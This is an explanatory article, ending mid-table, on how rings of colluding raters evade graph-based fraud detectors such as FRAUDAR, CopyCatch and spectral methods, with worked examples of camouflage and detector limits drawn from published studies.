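# How colluding raters hide from graph-based detectors, and how fast they adapt

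## Rating rings and the traces they leave in a graph

Many online services rank products, sellers, software and people by user ratings. A rating ring is a group of raters who coordinate their ratings to raise or lower chosen targets. The raters may be people, fake accounts, hijacked accounts or software agents. A target may be a product, an account, a scientific paper or a software agent. Ratings here include five-star reviews, Facebook Likes, Twitter follows and stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software.

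In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public activity record from July 2019 to December 2024 and found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 software projects with fake star campaigns. Some merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some developers meet on exchange platforms and star each other's projects, forming a closed ring, in which the raters are also the targets. Closed rings also exist in science, where researchers submitting papers to a conference have arranged to review each other's work.

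A platform that wants to find rings can examine the text of the ratings or the pattern of who rated whom. Text has become weak evidence. In experiments by Meng, Harvey and colleagues (*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8 percent accuracy, which is about chance, and large language models did no better. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a specially trained detector did well, but also studies in which such detectors failed when the model behind the fake reviews was unknown.

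A rating ring can reword its fake reviews as often as it likes, but the pattern of links they create between accounts and products is harder to disguise. A fake review helps a product only if some account posts it on that product, so fake reviews "unavoidably" add these links, as *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues) puts it. The ring cannot remove the links, because they are what the customer is paying for.

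### The graph of raters and targets

A graph consists of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Ratings form a two-sided, or bipartite, graph with raters on one side, targets on the other and an edge for every rating. The same information fits in a table with a row for each rater, a column for each target and a 1 wherever a rating exists. Nearly all the cells are empty. In a sample of Amazon reviews that Hooi and colleagues used, with 2,000 users and 2,000 products, only about 2,400 of the four million cells held a review.

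Suppose a ring of 20 raters has 10 customers, and each rater rates all 10 of these targets, for a total of 200 ratings. If the ring's rows and columns are next to each other in the table, the ratings form a solid rectangle 20 cells high and 10 wide. A block is a set of raters and targets together with the ratings between them.

Rings leave such a conspicuous trace because they are short of accounts. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) describe this shortage on Facebook in *CopyCatch*. Each user can Like a Page only once, and the company's defences against phishing, malware and fake accounts make it hard for an attacker to control many accounts, so the attacker has to use the same few on many Pages. If a ring owns 20 accounts and has promised each customer 20 ratings, every account must rate every target.

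Two numbers describe how full a block is. Edge density is the share of all possible ratings inside the block that actually exist, which here is 200 out of 20 × 10, or 100 percent. The density score is the total weight of the ratings inside the block divided by the number of raters and targets in it. If every rating has a weight of 1, the example gives

200 / (20 + 10) = 6.67.

Edge density alone is a poor way to identify a ring, because one reviewer and the only product they reviewed also form a block with an edge density of 100 percent. The raw number of ratings doesn't work either, since the whole graph always has the most. Hooi and colleagues show that the density score avoids both problems. It is higher for the larger of two blocks when one contains the other and their edge density is the same, and higher for the block with fewer members when their total weight is the same. In the example,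 an eleventh target rated by all 20 raters would raise the score to 220/31, or 7.10. An outside product rated by only three of them would lower it to 203/31, or 6.55, so a search for the highest score leaves that product out.

Chance almost never fills a block of this size. In a random graph with a million raters, a million targets and three million ratings, the expected number of complete 20-by-10 blocks is around 10<sup>−950</sup>. *Inferring lockstep behavior from connectivity pattern in large graphs* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of comparison to decide which blocks are too big and too dense to be accidents. On Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, Jiang and colleagues found a block with 83,208 followers in which 81.3 percent of the possible links existed. But honest people don't link at random either, and the paper notes that actors and directors who keep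 making films together also produce dense blocks, as do patent owners who cite the relevant patents of their own community.

### When the raters are also the targets

Where agents rate each other, a one-sided graph is more natural, with one node for each agent and an arrow from A to B if A has rated B. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such a graph for scientific conferences, where reviewers "bid" on the papers they would like to review. An arrow runs from one reviewer to another if the first has bid on at least one of the second's papers.

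In a closed ring of 20 agents, each agent rates all the others but not itself, which gives 20 × 19 = 380 arrows and a density score of 380/20 = 19. If each member is split into two nodes, one as rater and one as target, the same ratings form a two-sided block, 20 by 20, that is full except for the diagonal. The number of nodes has doubled, so the density score falls to 380/40 = 9.5. A closed ring is therefore the running example with raters and targets merged, and the same detectors apply to it, but a score from a one-sided graph is not comparable with one from a two-sided graph.

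Closed rings also leave a trace called reciprocity, the share of ratings that the rated party returns. It is zero in the running example, where products do not rate anyone, and 100 percent in the closed ring of 20. Jecmen and colleagues attribute it to the quid pro quo that holds such a ring together. But members can also return favours indirectly. If A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, everyone gains without any pair swapping favours. AAAI 2021, a large artificial intelligence conference, barred paper assignments in which two reviewers would review each other, but that rule would not stop a circle of three.

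A closed ring is also fragile, because one exposed member leads investigators to all the others. *NetProbe* (Pandit, Chau and colleagues, 2007) gives this as a likely reason why fraudsters on the auction site eBay did not form groups whose members all traded with each other. They used the two-sided form instead, splitting their accounts into two kinds. "Accomplice" accounts behaved well towards everyone and gave good ratings to the "fraud" accounts, which later cheated buyers. eBay then closed the fraud accounts, but the accomplices survived and could support the next fraud.

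Groups of honest reviewers can be as dense as collusion rings. Jecmen and colleagues examined two sets of conference bids that they assumed were free of collusion, one mostly real and one synthetic, and found dense groups over a wide range of sizes and densities. A ring within that range does not stand out by its size and density, whatever algorithm the conference runs. Flagging groups on those measures therefore risks falsely accusing honest reviewers and damaging their reputations.

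### Lockstep

Lockstep means that several raters act on the same targets at nearly the same times. Beutel and colleagues define a group as in lockstep if at least *n* users all Liked the same *m* or more Pages and, for each Page, all their Likes fall within a set time window. Each Page has its own window, so if the 20 raters of the running example all rate the first target on a Monday and the second on a Thursday three weeks later, they are still in lockstep. A looser version of the definition also counts raters who miss some targets, such as one who rates only eight of the ten.

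Delivery deadlines push rings towards this pattern. He et al. argue that a merchant who promises delivery by a certain date can either use throwaway accounts that do almost nothing else or repeatedly reuse the same accounts in short bursts. Their detector looks for both behaviours. It found 81 percent of the projects and 76 percent of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed.

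The survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) treats large blocks whose ratings are also close in time as highly suggestive of fraud, though they are not proof. In *Spotting Suspicious Reviews via (Quasi-)clique Extraction* (2015), Jain, Chen and colleagues linked Yelp reviewers who had reviewed the same venues within a few days of each other, then looked for groups in which every pair was linked. The largest had 11 members. Many of the groups contained Yelp Scouts, whom Yelp pays to review venues in new areas.

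### How the main detectors work

**Dense-block detectors** search for the set of nodes with the highest density score. The usual method starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the node that contributes least to the score until none remain, and returns the highest-scoring set found along the way. FRAUDAR is a detector of this type that uses weights to reduce the effect of camouflage, the ratings that ring members give to outside targets to look normal.

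**Spectral detectors** break the table of ratings into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) prove that a complete block of *s* raters and *c* targets, with no links to the rest of the graph, has a leading singular value of √(*sc*). The ring in the running example has a value of √200, or about 14.1. Computing every pattern in a large graph takes too much computation, so these detectors keep only the strongest, generally fewer than 100. If the weakest pattern they keep has strength 30, the example ring does not appear in the results.

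**Belief propagation** estimates what kind of user each node is from its neighbours. *NetProbe* starts every user with equal odds of being a fraudster, an accomplice or honest. It then repeatedly updates each user's odds from those of their neighbours, using a table of which kinds tend to trade together. In that table, a user who trades with a fraudster has a 90 percent chance of being an accomplice.

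**Synchrony detectors** look directly for accounts that act in lockstep. The CopyCatch algorithm starts with some Pages and a time window for each, then shifts the windows and swaps the Pages as long as this brings in more accounts that acted together. A related system, SynchroTrap, compares the timed actions of pairs of accounts. Graph neural networks, a newer family of detectors, learn from examples which combinations of features indicate fraud, and classify each node from its own features and those of its neighbours.

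### What a ring wants, spends and knows

A ring wants to influence its target's standing, and the form of that influence varies. He and colleagues describe a project with 111 stars, at least 109 of which they suspect are fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Start-ups buy stars because some investors treat them as a sign of a viable product. Members of a conference ring bid on each other's papers because they want to be assigned to review them. The amount matters in every case, because a ring that posts no ratings is perfectly hidden but has no influence. Hooi and colleagues assume that a customer wants fake ratings to make up a noticeable fraction of all its ratings, since a purchase that changes nothing is wasted money.

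A ring needs accounts, ratings and time, and it risks losing the accounts. Ratings can be very cheap. In 2014, Shah and colleagues reported prices of a few dollars per thousand fake links. Accounts that survive are worth more, because after a ban the ring has to build new ones before it can sell again.

A ring's knowledge of the detector matters as much as its budget. Hooi and colleagues assume the ring knows everything, including the full graph and the detection method. They deliberately chose this worst case because a limit on fraud that holds against such a ring also holds against one that knows less. Real rings probably do know less. Irofti, Pătrașcu and Băltoiu (2019), in *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods*, observe that fraudsters usually can't see the whole graph. GitHub is an exception because its record of stars is public, so a ring there could calculate its own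 density score.

A ring between these extremes has read the published methods but does not know a platform's settings. Other rings see only which of their accounts the platform suspended and which of their ratings it deleted. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker could estimate the threshold of a spectral detector even from such outcomes, by launching attacks of different sizes. If a 40-by-40 block (strength 40) disappears and a 20-by-10 block (strength 14.1) survives, the threshold probably lies between the two strengths. Each trial uses up accounts, and the ring must wait for the result. Below, a "known detector" is one whose method, signals or thresholds the ring has learned from publications or from such trials.

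### Hiding, adapting and corrupting the training data

Discussions of evasion often conflate three activities that require different evidence. One is hiding, which means choosing ratings that the current detector does not flag. The 20 raters might also rate other products, divide the customers among themselves or spread the work over several months. Whether this succeeds depends on the graph and the algorithm, so researchers can study it on a computer without real fraudsters.

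Suppose the platform introduces a new check and suspends 12 of a ring's 20 accounts. The ring has to notice the loss, guess the reason, change its habits and replace the accounts. Adaptation time is the time from the change in the detector until the ring regains a stated share of its former success. It can't be inferred from a proof that some way to evade the detector exists.

A ring can corrupt the training data of detectors that learn from labelled examples, as graph neural networks commonly do. It might run accounts that behave much like its other accounts but stay harmless until the platform has labelled them honest, so that the next version of the detector classifies such behaviour as normal. A plain density score has no training stage, so a ring facing one can only change the ratings that go into it.

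## Camouflage: honest-looking ratings as cover

The simplest way for a ring to hide is camouflage, which means rating things that nobody paid it to rate. If each of the 20 raters in the running example also reviews a well-known phone and a popular novel, the ring adds 40 camouflage reviews to the graph and leaves the 200 reviews that customers bought unchanged. Realistic review text and convincing profiles are a different kind of disguise, because they don't change the graph.

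Rings can also get cover from ratings that nobody posted as camouflage. If a ring hijacks a real person's account, the owner's old ratings make the account look normal. Some real people sell an occasional review and otherwise write what they think, so most of their activity is genuine. A detector that uses only the graph can't distinguish either case from deliberate camouflage, because the graph doesn't record motives. The difference still matters when the platform responds, because closing a hijacked account punishes the victim, and deleting every review by a part-time fraudster removes honest opinions along with the fake ones.

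*On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (Ban and Duan, 2018) also describes "passive camouflage", in which honest users rate the ring's targets. The ring doesn't control these ratings, though Ban and Duan saw a Chinese microblogging site make users follow certain accounts. Below, "camouflage" refers only to ratings by ring members.

### Where the cover comes from

*Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three forms of camouflage. In the crudest, colluding raters rate honest targets at random. This takes no planning, but the result can look odd. Most products on a large site have few reviews, so random choices are mostly obscure products, and an account that has reviewed 90 of those does not resemble a normal customer.

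Members can instead favour popular targets, such as bestsellers and celebrities. This is closer to ordinary behaviour, because honest ratings also concentrate on these targets. They have so many honest raters that a few fake accounts hardly stand out.

Hijacked accounts are the third form, and they need no such planning because a real person chose the earlier ratings. Hooi and colleagues cite research on the market for Twitter followers, where a thousand followers cost between $20 and $100. Sellers often used hijacked accounts to inflate follower counts and post advertisements.

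A ring can also build its own honest-looking accounts by posting ordinary reviews from them for a long time before the first paid one. On sites that rank reviewers, the ordinary reviews also raise an account's status. A study of the Chinese review site Dianping, described below, found thousands of these accounts.

### Earlier versions in file sharing and recommender systems

Designers of file-sharing networks were already dealing with this tactic in the early 2000s. Users downloaded files directly from each other's computers, and some passed off fake files as real. EigenTrust, a reputation algorithm for such networks, gives each participant a trust score based on how others rate their files. A rating counts for more if the rater has a high score. A few participants whom the operators trust from the start anchor the calculation.

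In one simulation, where 40 percent of participants were malicious and vouched for each other, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87 percent to about 10 percent. Ratings from inside the ring counted for little, so the malicious participants needed good ratings from honest people, which they could earn only by sometimes supplying real files. In a second simulation, they did so. The damage peaked when they supplied real files half the time, with fake files making up 28 percent of downloads even though only 20 of the 73 participants were malicious.

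Collusion was even more effective when malicious participants split the work. Some supplied only real files and used their good reputations to vouch for others who supplied only fakes, like the accomplices on eBay. With about 500 real uploads, the split ring got about 5,000 fake files downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when every malicious participant did both jobs. But the split ring had 40 members and the other had 20, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage. EigenTrust had no defense against a participant who sends a virus once in every hundred files and otherwise behaves perfectly.

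Camouflage is easier for a fake product reviewer than for a file-sharer in these networks. The file-sharer has to earn ratings from honest people by behaving well, while the reviewer only has to give ratings to honest targets.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products that similar users liked, are closer to the running example. An attacker creates fake users who give the target film a top score, then adds ratings of other films to their profiles. These filler ratings make the profiles look ordinary. They also make the fake users resemble real customers, which is necessary for the fake top scores to affect those customers' recommendations.

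In Williams (2006), a technical report from DePaul University, adding fake users equal to 5 percent of the original user base raised the undefended system's predicted rating for the target film by 1.4 points on a five-point scale. The report also tests a detector trained on several known recipes for fake profiles, one of which gives every filler film roughly its average score. These profiles were hard to detect when short but easy when long, because the extra camouflage ratings showed that the fake users agreed with the average far more consistently than real people, whose tastes vary.

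Williams expected attackers to respond by departing from known attack patterns, calling the results "obfuscated" attacks. *Detection of obfuscated attacks in collaborative recommender systems*, a conference paper by Williams, Mobasher and colleagues from the same year, also addressed this problem. Zunping Cheng and Neil Hurley later presented "diverse and obfuscated" attacks at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. Their abstract singles out an accurate detector that groups fake profiles by similarity.

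A rating ring faces the same danger. If all 20 raters choose the same 10 obscure products as camouflage, the full block has 20 raters and 20 targets, and its density score rises from 6.67 to 10 (400/40). Camouflage can help only if members choose different targets from one another or targets that many honest people also rate.

### What camouflage does to a detector

As Hooi and colleagues point out, many detectors look for groups that are dense inside and have few links to the rest of the graph. Camouflage attacks the second condition. A member of the example ring who has 10 paid ratings and adds *k* others keeps a share of

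10 / (10 + *k*)

inside the ring.

| Camouflage ratings per member | Share of members' ratings inside the ring | Total ratings posted by the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 10 | 50% | 400 |
| 90 | 10% | 2,000 |

A rule that flags groups with at least 80 percent of their ratings inside would catch the ring in the first row and miss it in the other two. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would catch it in all three, but would also flag many honest groups, such as neighbours who review the same cafés. The ring can choose any share if it is willing to post the ratings needed.

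**Spectral detectors** have more trouble recognizing a camouflaged ring, even though camouflage doesn't make the ring's pattern in the table of ratings any fainter. If each member adds 90 ratings of products that nobody else rates, the strength of the pattern rises from √200 (14.1) to √290 (17.0). Some spectral methods plot each account by its weight in two patterns at a time. Members of an isolated ring have weight in only one of the two, so they line up along an axis. Once they also rate popular products, they gain weight in the patterns of ordinary customers and move away from the axis.

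In the extreme case, all 20 members rate the same 90 bestsellers. Their rows in the table are then identical across 100 products, so a detector can't use those rows alone to tell the 10 paid targets from the 90 bestsellers. The bestsellers' thousands of real customers are also part of this pattern. A detector may find the pattern easily, but it mostly reflects which products are popular.

**Belief propagation** is vulnerable because it infers whether an account is fraudulent from the targets it rates. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each suspicious target doubles the odds that an account is fraudulent, and each honest-looking target cuts them by a fifth. Starting from even odds, a member with 10 paid ratings and no camouflage ends at 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1 in favour of fraud. Ten camouflage ratings reduce this to about 110 to 1, and 31 bring it back to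 roughly even. With 90, the account looks almost certainly honest. A real system repeats such updates across the whole graph, so the member also makes the honest targets look more suspicious. A bestseller with thousands of honest raters is barely affected, which is another reason for colluders to choose popular targets as camouflage.

The same dilution affects graph neural networks that simply average over an account's neighbours. CARE-GNN, a later model, is designed to leave misleading neighbours out of the average.

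The clearest reported damage is to CatchSync, a 2014 detector that relies on an account's number of links and its HITS score, which is high for accounts that link to the same targets as other high-scoring accounts. Ban and Duan planted a ring of 200 fake accounts in a set of Amazon reviews of office products and varied the number of targets up to 25. When every account rated every target without camouflage, CatchSync found the ring perfectly, even with only two targets. In other runs, each account added as many camouflage ratings as the ring had targets, or half as many, which Ban and Duan say "destroys CatchSync's effectiveness". In a run with 20 targets and 20 camouflage ratings per account, where the ring had only about 60 percent of its possible links, the fake accounts no longer differed from honest ones in either measure.

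Ban and Duan also planted 10 rings at a time in six sets of Amazon reviews. Three of the rings used camouflage, and three others had passive camouflage. Ban and Duan measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. CatchSync scored between 0.70 and 0.84. These scores don't isolate the effect of camouflage, because the paper reports no scores for the same rings without it, and some rings also had missing links. Ban and Duan were also promoting a rival method. The single-ring test is better evidence because it changes only the ring's camouflage.

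### Elite accounts on Dianping

In these tests the researchers invented both the ring and its camouflage. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter*, studied real camouflaged accounts on Dianping, where people review restaurants, hotels and other local businesses. They call these accounts "elite Sybils". A Sybil is one of many accounts controlled by a single party. Some were fake accounts that posted unpaid reviews as cover. Others belonged to real, highly ranked reviewers who took paid work on the side.

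The researchers posed as reviewers for hire and watched the trade for a month without posting any fake reviews. Shops place orders with an organiser, and "leaders" recruit the reviewers. A leader either writes the review or approves its content and timing, and pays only after the review has stayed online for three to seven days. One organisation promised customers a second round of reviews if Dianping deleted the first.

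Pay depended on the star rank Dianping gave the account. A review from an account with no stars or one star earned $0.30, one from a three-star account $1.50, and one from a five- or six-star account $5.98. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to high-ranking reviewers' greater influence and the lower risk that Dianping would delete their reviews. Cultivating a three-star account using an organiser's tutorial cost $6. Its instructions covered the profile details and included writing many ordinary reviews before the first paid job. A three-star account earned $1.20 more per review than a one-star account, so the extra pay would cover the $6 after five fake reviews, not counting the work of writing the ordinary ones.

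Zheng and colleagues measured the trade using about 10.5 million reviews that 3.6 million users posted between January 2014 and June 2015. They counted two reviews as matching if, at about the same time, both gave the same store one star or both gave it five stars. The similarity of two accounts was the share of their combined reviews that matched. Two members of the running example who post their paid ratings together would score 100 percent without camouflage, 50 percent if each added 10 separate camouflage ratings, and 10 percent if each added 90. Grouping accounts by this measure exposed 566 rings containing about 22,000 ordinary fake accounts but missed most elite accounts.

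To find the elite accounts, the researchers used the exposed rings to work out when each store's fake-review campaign had been running, then scored the remaining accounts by how many of their reviews fell inside those periods. An honest diner may happen to visit a restaurant during one campaign, but is unlikely to do so repeatedly. This method flagged 12,292 accounts.

For more than 80 percent of the elite accounts, only about 20 percent of the reviews were fake. In the running example, that would be 40 camouflage ratings for every 10 paid ones. Dianping's own filter had caught less than 33.7 percent of the elite accounts' fake reviews. By contrast, 80 percent of ordinary fake accounts lost more than 90 percent of their reviews. Elite accounts also posted more fake reviews each, which suggests that an account with good cover lasts long enough to do more paid work.

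Camouflage may not be the only reason for the elite accounts' success. They also had higher ranks, wrote better reviews with photographs and spread their work over more time, and the study can't separate these effects. The accuracy figures also have limits. Zheng and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen flagged accounts by hand and confirmed 90.7 percent, but their criteria included taking part in many campaigns, which the detector had also looked for. They could not count the elite accounts the detector missed. The data collection began with four stores known to have used the same organisation and spread outwards from there, so it is not a random sample of Dianping.

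The elite accounts still had to review the same stores. Zheng and colleagues tried a simple alarm that went off when known elite accounts posted more than about seven reviews of one store within seven days. It caught 90.4 percent of the campaigns, and 57 percent when they used only the first quarter of each campaign. A platform would probably do less well, because the researchers had identified these accounts from the same campaigns they tested the alarm on. But the result fits how camouflage works. It dilutes the paid ratings without removing any of them, so the density score of the 20-by-10 block is 6.67 in every row of the table above. Detectors such as FRAUDAR build on that fact.

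### What camouflage costs

The most obvious drawback of camouflage is the extra work. A reviewer who writes one cover review for every paid one does twice the work for the same money, and one who writes nine does ten times the work. This hardly matters where a rating is a single click, as with a Like or a GitHub star, but a convincing review on Dianping needs text and photographs. Language models have made the text easy to produce, but the extra work is still substantial. Many fraudsters on Dianping skipped camouflage and kept replacing low-ranking accounts, which cost little to create or buy. Fraudsters also lose more when the platform closes an account they have spent time building up.

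Camouflage can also help the customer's competitors. Suppose a competing restaurant has 10 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, and all 20 ring members give it five stars. Its average rises to 4.5. The same 20 ratings would move a restaurant with 1,000 reviews only from 3.50 to 3.53. The ring can therefore limit the damage by choosing popular targets, or ones that don't compete with its customers. It could also give average scores, but the fake film raters that Williams studied gave themselves away by doing that too consistently.

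When each rater has few votes, camouflage uses up votes that the ring could have sold. Suppose a site allows each account 12 ratings. A member who rates all 10 customers has two left for camouflage, so at least 10/12, or 83 percent, of that member's ratings go to customers. To lower that share to 50 percent, each member would have to give six ratings to customers and six to outsiders, and the 20-member ring would deliver only 120 of the 200 ratings it had promised. In conference bidding, a reviewer who bids on other papers for show may also have to review one of those instead of the paper the ring wanted.

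## Scores that camouflage cannot lower

Camouflage leaves every paid rating in place, so it shouldn't affect a detector that counts only the ratings inside a group. FRAUDAR (Hooi et al., 2016) uses this idea to score groups, search quickly for high-scoring ones, and limit how many fake ratings a ring can hide. The limit depends on assumptions about honest users that don't always hold.

### The score and the search

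FRAUDAR gives each set S of raters and targets the score

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of raters and targets in the set, and f(S) is the total weight of the ratings between them. A platform with other evidence, such as suspicious review text, can include it in f(S) by adding weight to a rating or an account. Without such evidence, and with every rating weighted 1, g(S) is the plain density score, which is 200/30 = 6.67 for the running example of 20 raters and 10 targets.

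Hooi and colleagues also considered dividing by the square root of the product of the number of raters and the number of targets. The ring would then score 200/√200, or 14.1, but a single bestseller with 10,000 reviewers would score 100. Under FRAUDAR's formula, the bestseller and its reviewers score just under 1, because each reviewer adds one rating and one member to the group.

A large graph contains too many sets of nodes to check one by one, so FRAUDAR adapts a greedy method that Moses Charikar published in 2000. It repeatedly removes the node whose ratings within the remaining set have the lowest total weight.

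Suppose each of the 20 ring members posts 90 camouflage ratings, each on a different product that nobody else has rated, and the graph contains only the ring members, their paid targets and these products. With 2,000 ratings and 1,830 nodes, the graph scores 1.09. Each camouflage product has one rating, each paid target has 20 and each ring member has 100. FRAUDAR therefore removes the 1,800 camouflage products first, and the score rises to 6.67 when only the ring members and their targets are left. Removing a ring member next lowers it to 190/29, or 6.55. No later set scores higher than 6.67, so FRAUDAR returns exactly the ring members and their targets.

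In a messier graph, the greedy method can miss the highest-scoring set, but the set it finds always scores at least half as much. To show why, we write S* for the highest-scoring set and g* for its score.

1. Every member of S* contributes at least g* to it. If one contributed less, removing it would raise the score, and S* would not be the best set.
2. Just before FRAUDAR removes its first member of S*, the remaining set X still contains all of S*. That member therefore contributes at least g* to X too, since any extra nodes in X can only add ratings.
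3. FRAUDAR always removes the node that contributes least, so every node in X contributes at least g*. Together they contribute at least g* × |X|.
4. This total counts each rating twice, once for the rater and once for the target. So f(X) is at least g* × |X| / 2, and X scores at least g*/2.

X is one of the sets FRAUDAR saw, and it returns the best of them.

### Why the weight depends on the target

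Plain density makes popular products look suspicious. Many people have seen the same famous films, so the films and their reviewers form a dense block without any collusion. FRAUDAR reduces this problem by giving each rating a weight of

1 / log(d + 5)

where d is the number of ratings its target has received from anyone. Search engines use a similar rule when they give less weight to words that appear in many documents. With natural logarithms, a rating of a ring target that has 20 ratings weighs 0.311, while a rating of a film that has 1,000 weighs 0.145.

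The weight has to fall slowly as d grows. If it were 1/d, each of the ring's 200 ratings would weigh 1/20, and the ring would score 10/30, or 0.33. A lone reviewer and a product nobody else has reviewed would score higher, at 0.5. With the logarithm, the ring scores 200 × 0.311 / 30 = 2.07 and the pair scores 0.28.

Hooi and colleagues call a score camouflage-resistant if ring members can't lower their own block's score with any amount of camouflage. A score has this property if the weight of each rating depends only on how many ratings its target has. Camouflage ratings go to targets outside the block, so the ratings inside it stay the same. The block's targets also keep the same number of ratings, so the weights inside the block don't change either.

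The proof fails if the weight depends on the rater, with d as the number of ratings the account has posted, a rule that might seem sensible because very active reviewers are often just enthusiasts. Under this rule, each camouflage rating increases d, which reduces the weight of all the account's paid ratings.

| Camouflage ratings per member | Plain density score | Score weighted by target | Score weighted by rater |
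|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 90 | 6.67 | 2.07 | 1.43 |

The ring also cannot hide by making honest groups look more suspicious than itself. Camouflage adds no ratings within a group of only honest raters and honest targets. If anything, it lowers that group's score, because each rating counts for less when its target has more ratings.

### How many fake ratings can stay hidden

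FRAUDAR is guaranteed to return a block that scores at least half as much as the best block in the graph, and this also limits the total weight of the ratings in a hidden ring. If the returned block scores g, no block can score more than 2g, so the ratings in a ring with *m* raters and *n* targets have a total weight of at most 2(*m* + *n*)g.

To turn this weight into a number of ratings, Hooi and colleagues assume that fake ratings make up at least a share λ of each target's total. Each target has at most *m* fake ratings, one from each member, so it has at most *m*/λ ratings altogether. Each of the ring's ratings therefore weighs at least 1/log(*m*/λ + c), where c is the constant 5 from above. It follows that the ring can contain at most

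2(*m* + *n*) · g · log(*m*/λ + c)

ratings. For the running example with λ = 0.5, this comes to 228g. If FRAUDAR's best block scored 0.5, a ring of this size could contain no more than 114 ratings, well short of the 200 it promised.

The limit can be strict on real data. Hooi and colleagues calculated that a ring of 50 fake accounts in a set of TripAdvisor reviews would have to keep its edge density below 2 percent for any number of customers from 100 to 1,000. At 2 percent, each customer would get an average of one fake rating, which is hardly worth paying for.

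But the share λ varies between customers. Suppose the ring's 10 customers are established businesses, each with 180 honest ratings in addition to the 20 fake ones. Each customer then has 200 ratings instead of 20, and the ring's score drops from 2.07 to 1.25. The ring doesn't control the honest ratings, but it can choose customers who already have them, although its ratings then raise the average less. If the honest ratings average 3.5 stars, 20 five-star ratings lift a business with 20 honest ratings to 4.25 stars, but one with 180 only to 3.65.

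A ring with enough accounts can produce the same drop on its own by having 180 throwaway accounts rate each target and nothing else. The proof doesn't cover these ratings, because they go to the ring's own targets and so aren't camouflage.

Ban and Duan point out a related weakness when raters far outnumber targets. If 2,000 accounts instead of 20 rate the same 10 targets, the plain density score rises only from 6.67 to 9.95, and it can never reach 10. FRAUDAR's weighted score falls from 2.07 to 1.31 because it gives less weight to ratings of popular targets, so the larger fraud looks less suspicious.

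### Honest groups and the missing threshold

FRAUDAR also works only if honest groups score lower than the ring. A group of 50 film fans who had all reviewed the same 50 films, each with 1,000 reviews in total, would score 2,500 × 0.145 / 100, or 3.62, compared with the ring's 2.07. Weighting does narrow the gap, since the plain density scores are 25 for the fans and 6.67 for the ring.

In their 2017 version of the paper, Hooi and colleagues prove that FRAUDAR's result must include at least one member or target of the ring if the ring scores more than twice as high as the best honest block. They also prove that FRAUDAR misses the ring completely if every node in it has a coreness below half the highest honest coreness. A node's coreness is the highest value *r* for which the node belongs to some set whose members all contribute at least *r*. The fans have a coreness of at least 7.23 (50 ×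 0.145). Without camouflage, the ring's nodes have a coreness of 3.11 (10 × 0.311), less than half as high, so FRAUDAR is certain to miss them.

An operator could delete the fans' block from the graph and run FRAUDAR again, which might then find the ring. But the operator would have to decide when to stop, because FRAUDAR always returns a block, even from a graph without any fraud.

The limit on hidden ratings has the same gap. Its g comes from a graph that may already contain the ring, so a high-scoring ring can raise its own limit. A platform could instead take g from a period it believes was free of fraud and raise an alarm whenever a later result scores above g. Any new ring that scores more than 2g would set off this alarm. A new group of enthusiasts might also set it off. If a ring was already active in that period, the threshold is too high.

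In the four datasets that Hooi and colleagues examined, the ease of detecting fraud depended more on a graph's densest blocks than on its overall density. A set of Wikipedia votes was more than five times as dense as a set of Amazon reviews, but fraud was easier to detect among the votes.

*CABAL* (2026), a simulation of reviewers bidding on papers, shows that honest groups can badly mislead a detector. Three detectors that look for small dense groups each flagged between 15 and 20 reviewers. When 47 reviewers colluded, each detector caught about 12 of them. One of the three also flagged 14 of those 47 in a simulation where nobody colluded. It was mostly flagging reviewers with similar interests, who bid on the same papers even without colluding.

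### Tests on planted and real rings

To test FRAUDAR's accuracy, Hooi and colleagues planted rings of 200 fake users and 200 fake products in their sample of 2,000 Amazon users and 2,000 products. They tried four settings: no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage on popular products and hijacked accounts. In the two settings with added camouflage, each fake user posted about as many camouflage ratings as fake ratings. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged users who are fake with the share of fake users who are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

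FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 in all four settings once the ring's edge density reached 0.04, when each fake user rated about 8 of the 200 fake products. SpokEn, a spectral detector, reached 0.9 only at densities above 0.06 and only without camouflage. In another test, honest users also rated the ring's targets, at half the ring's density, and FRAUDAR did about as well.

Camouflage on popular products made sparse rings easier to catch. The fake users' camouflage ratings clustered on a few bestsellers, so the ring and the bestsellers together formed a denser block than the ring alone. FRAUDAR then returned the ring along with a few innocent bestsellers, when it might otherwise have missed the ring.

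These tests were fairly easy, though. The average user in the sample had written only 1.2 reviews, so a ring whose members had each posted eight fake ones stood out. *HoloScope* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2017) used a harder graph from BeerAdvocate, a beer review site where very active reviewers and popular beers form a dense honest core. FRAUDAR's accuracy there dropped quickly once the planted ring's density fell below 70 percent. The gap between 4 and 70 percent suggests that FRAUDAR's performance depends heavily on how honest users behave.

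The best evidence from a real graph comes from Twitter. Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion follows between 41.7 million users, collected in July 2009. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts in which 68 percent of all possible follows existed. The researchers then mixed random samples of 125 accounts from each side with two control groups of 100 accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged. The people who judged the accounts saw only profiles and tweets and did not know which group each account came from.

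| Group | Judged fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 40% |
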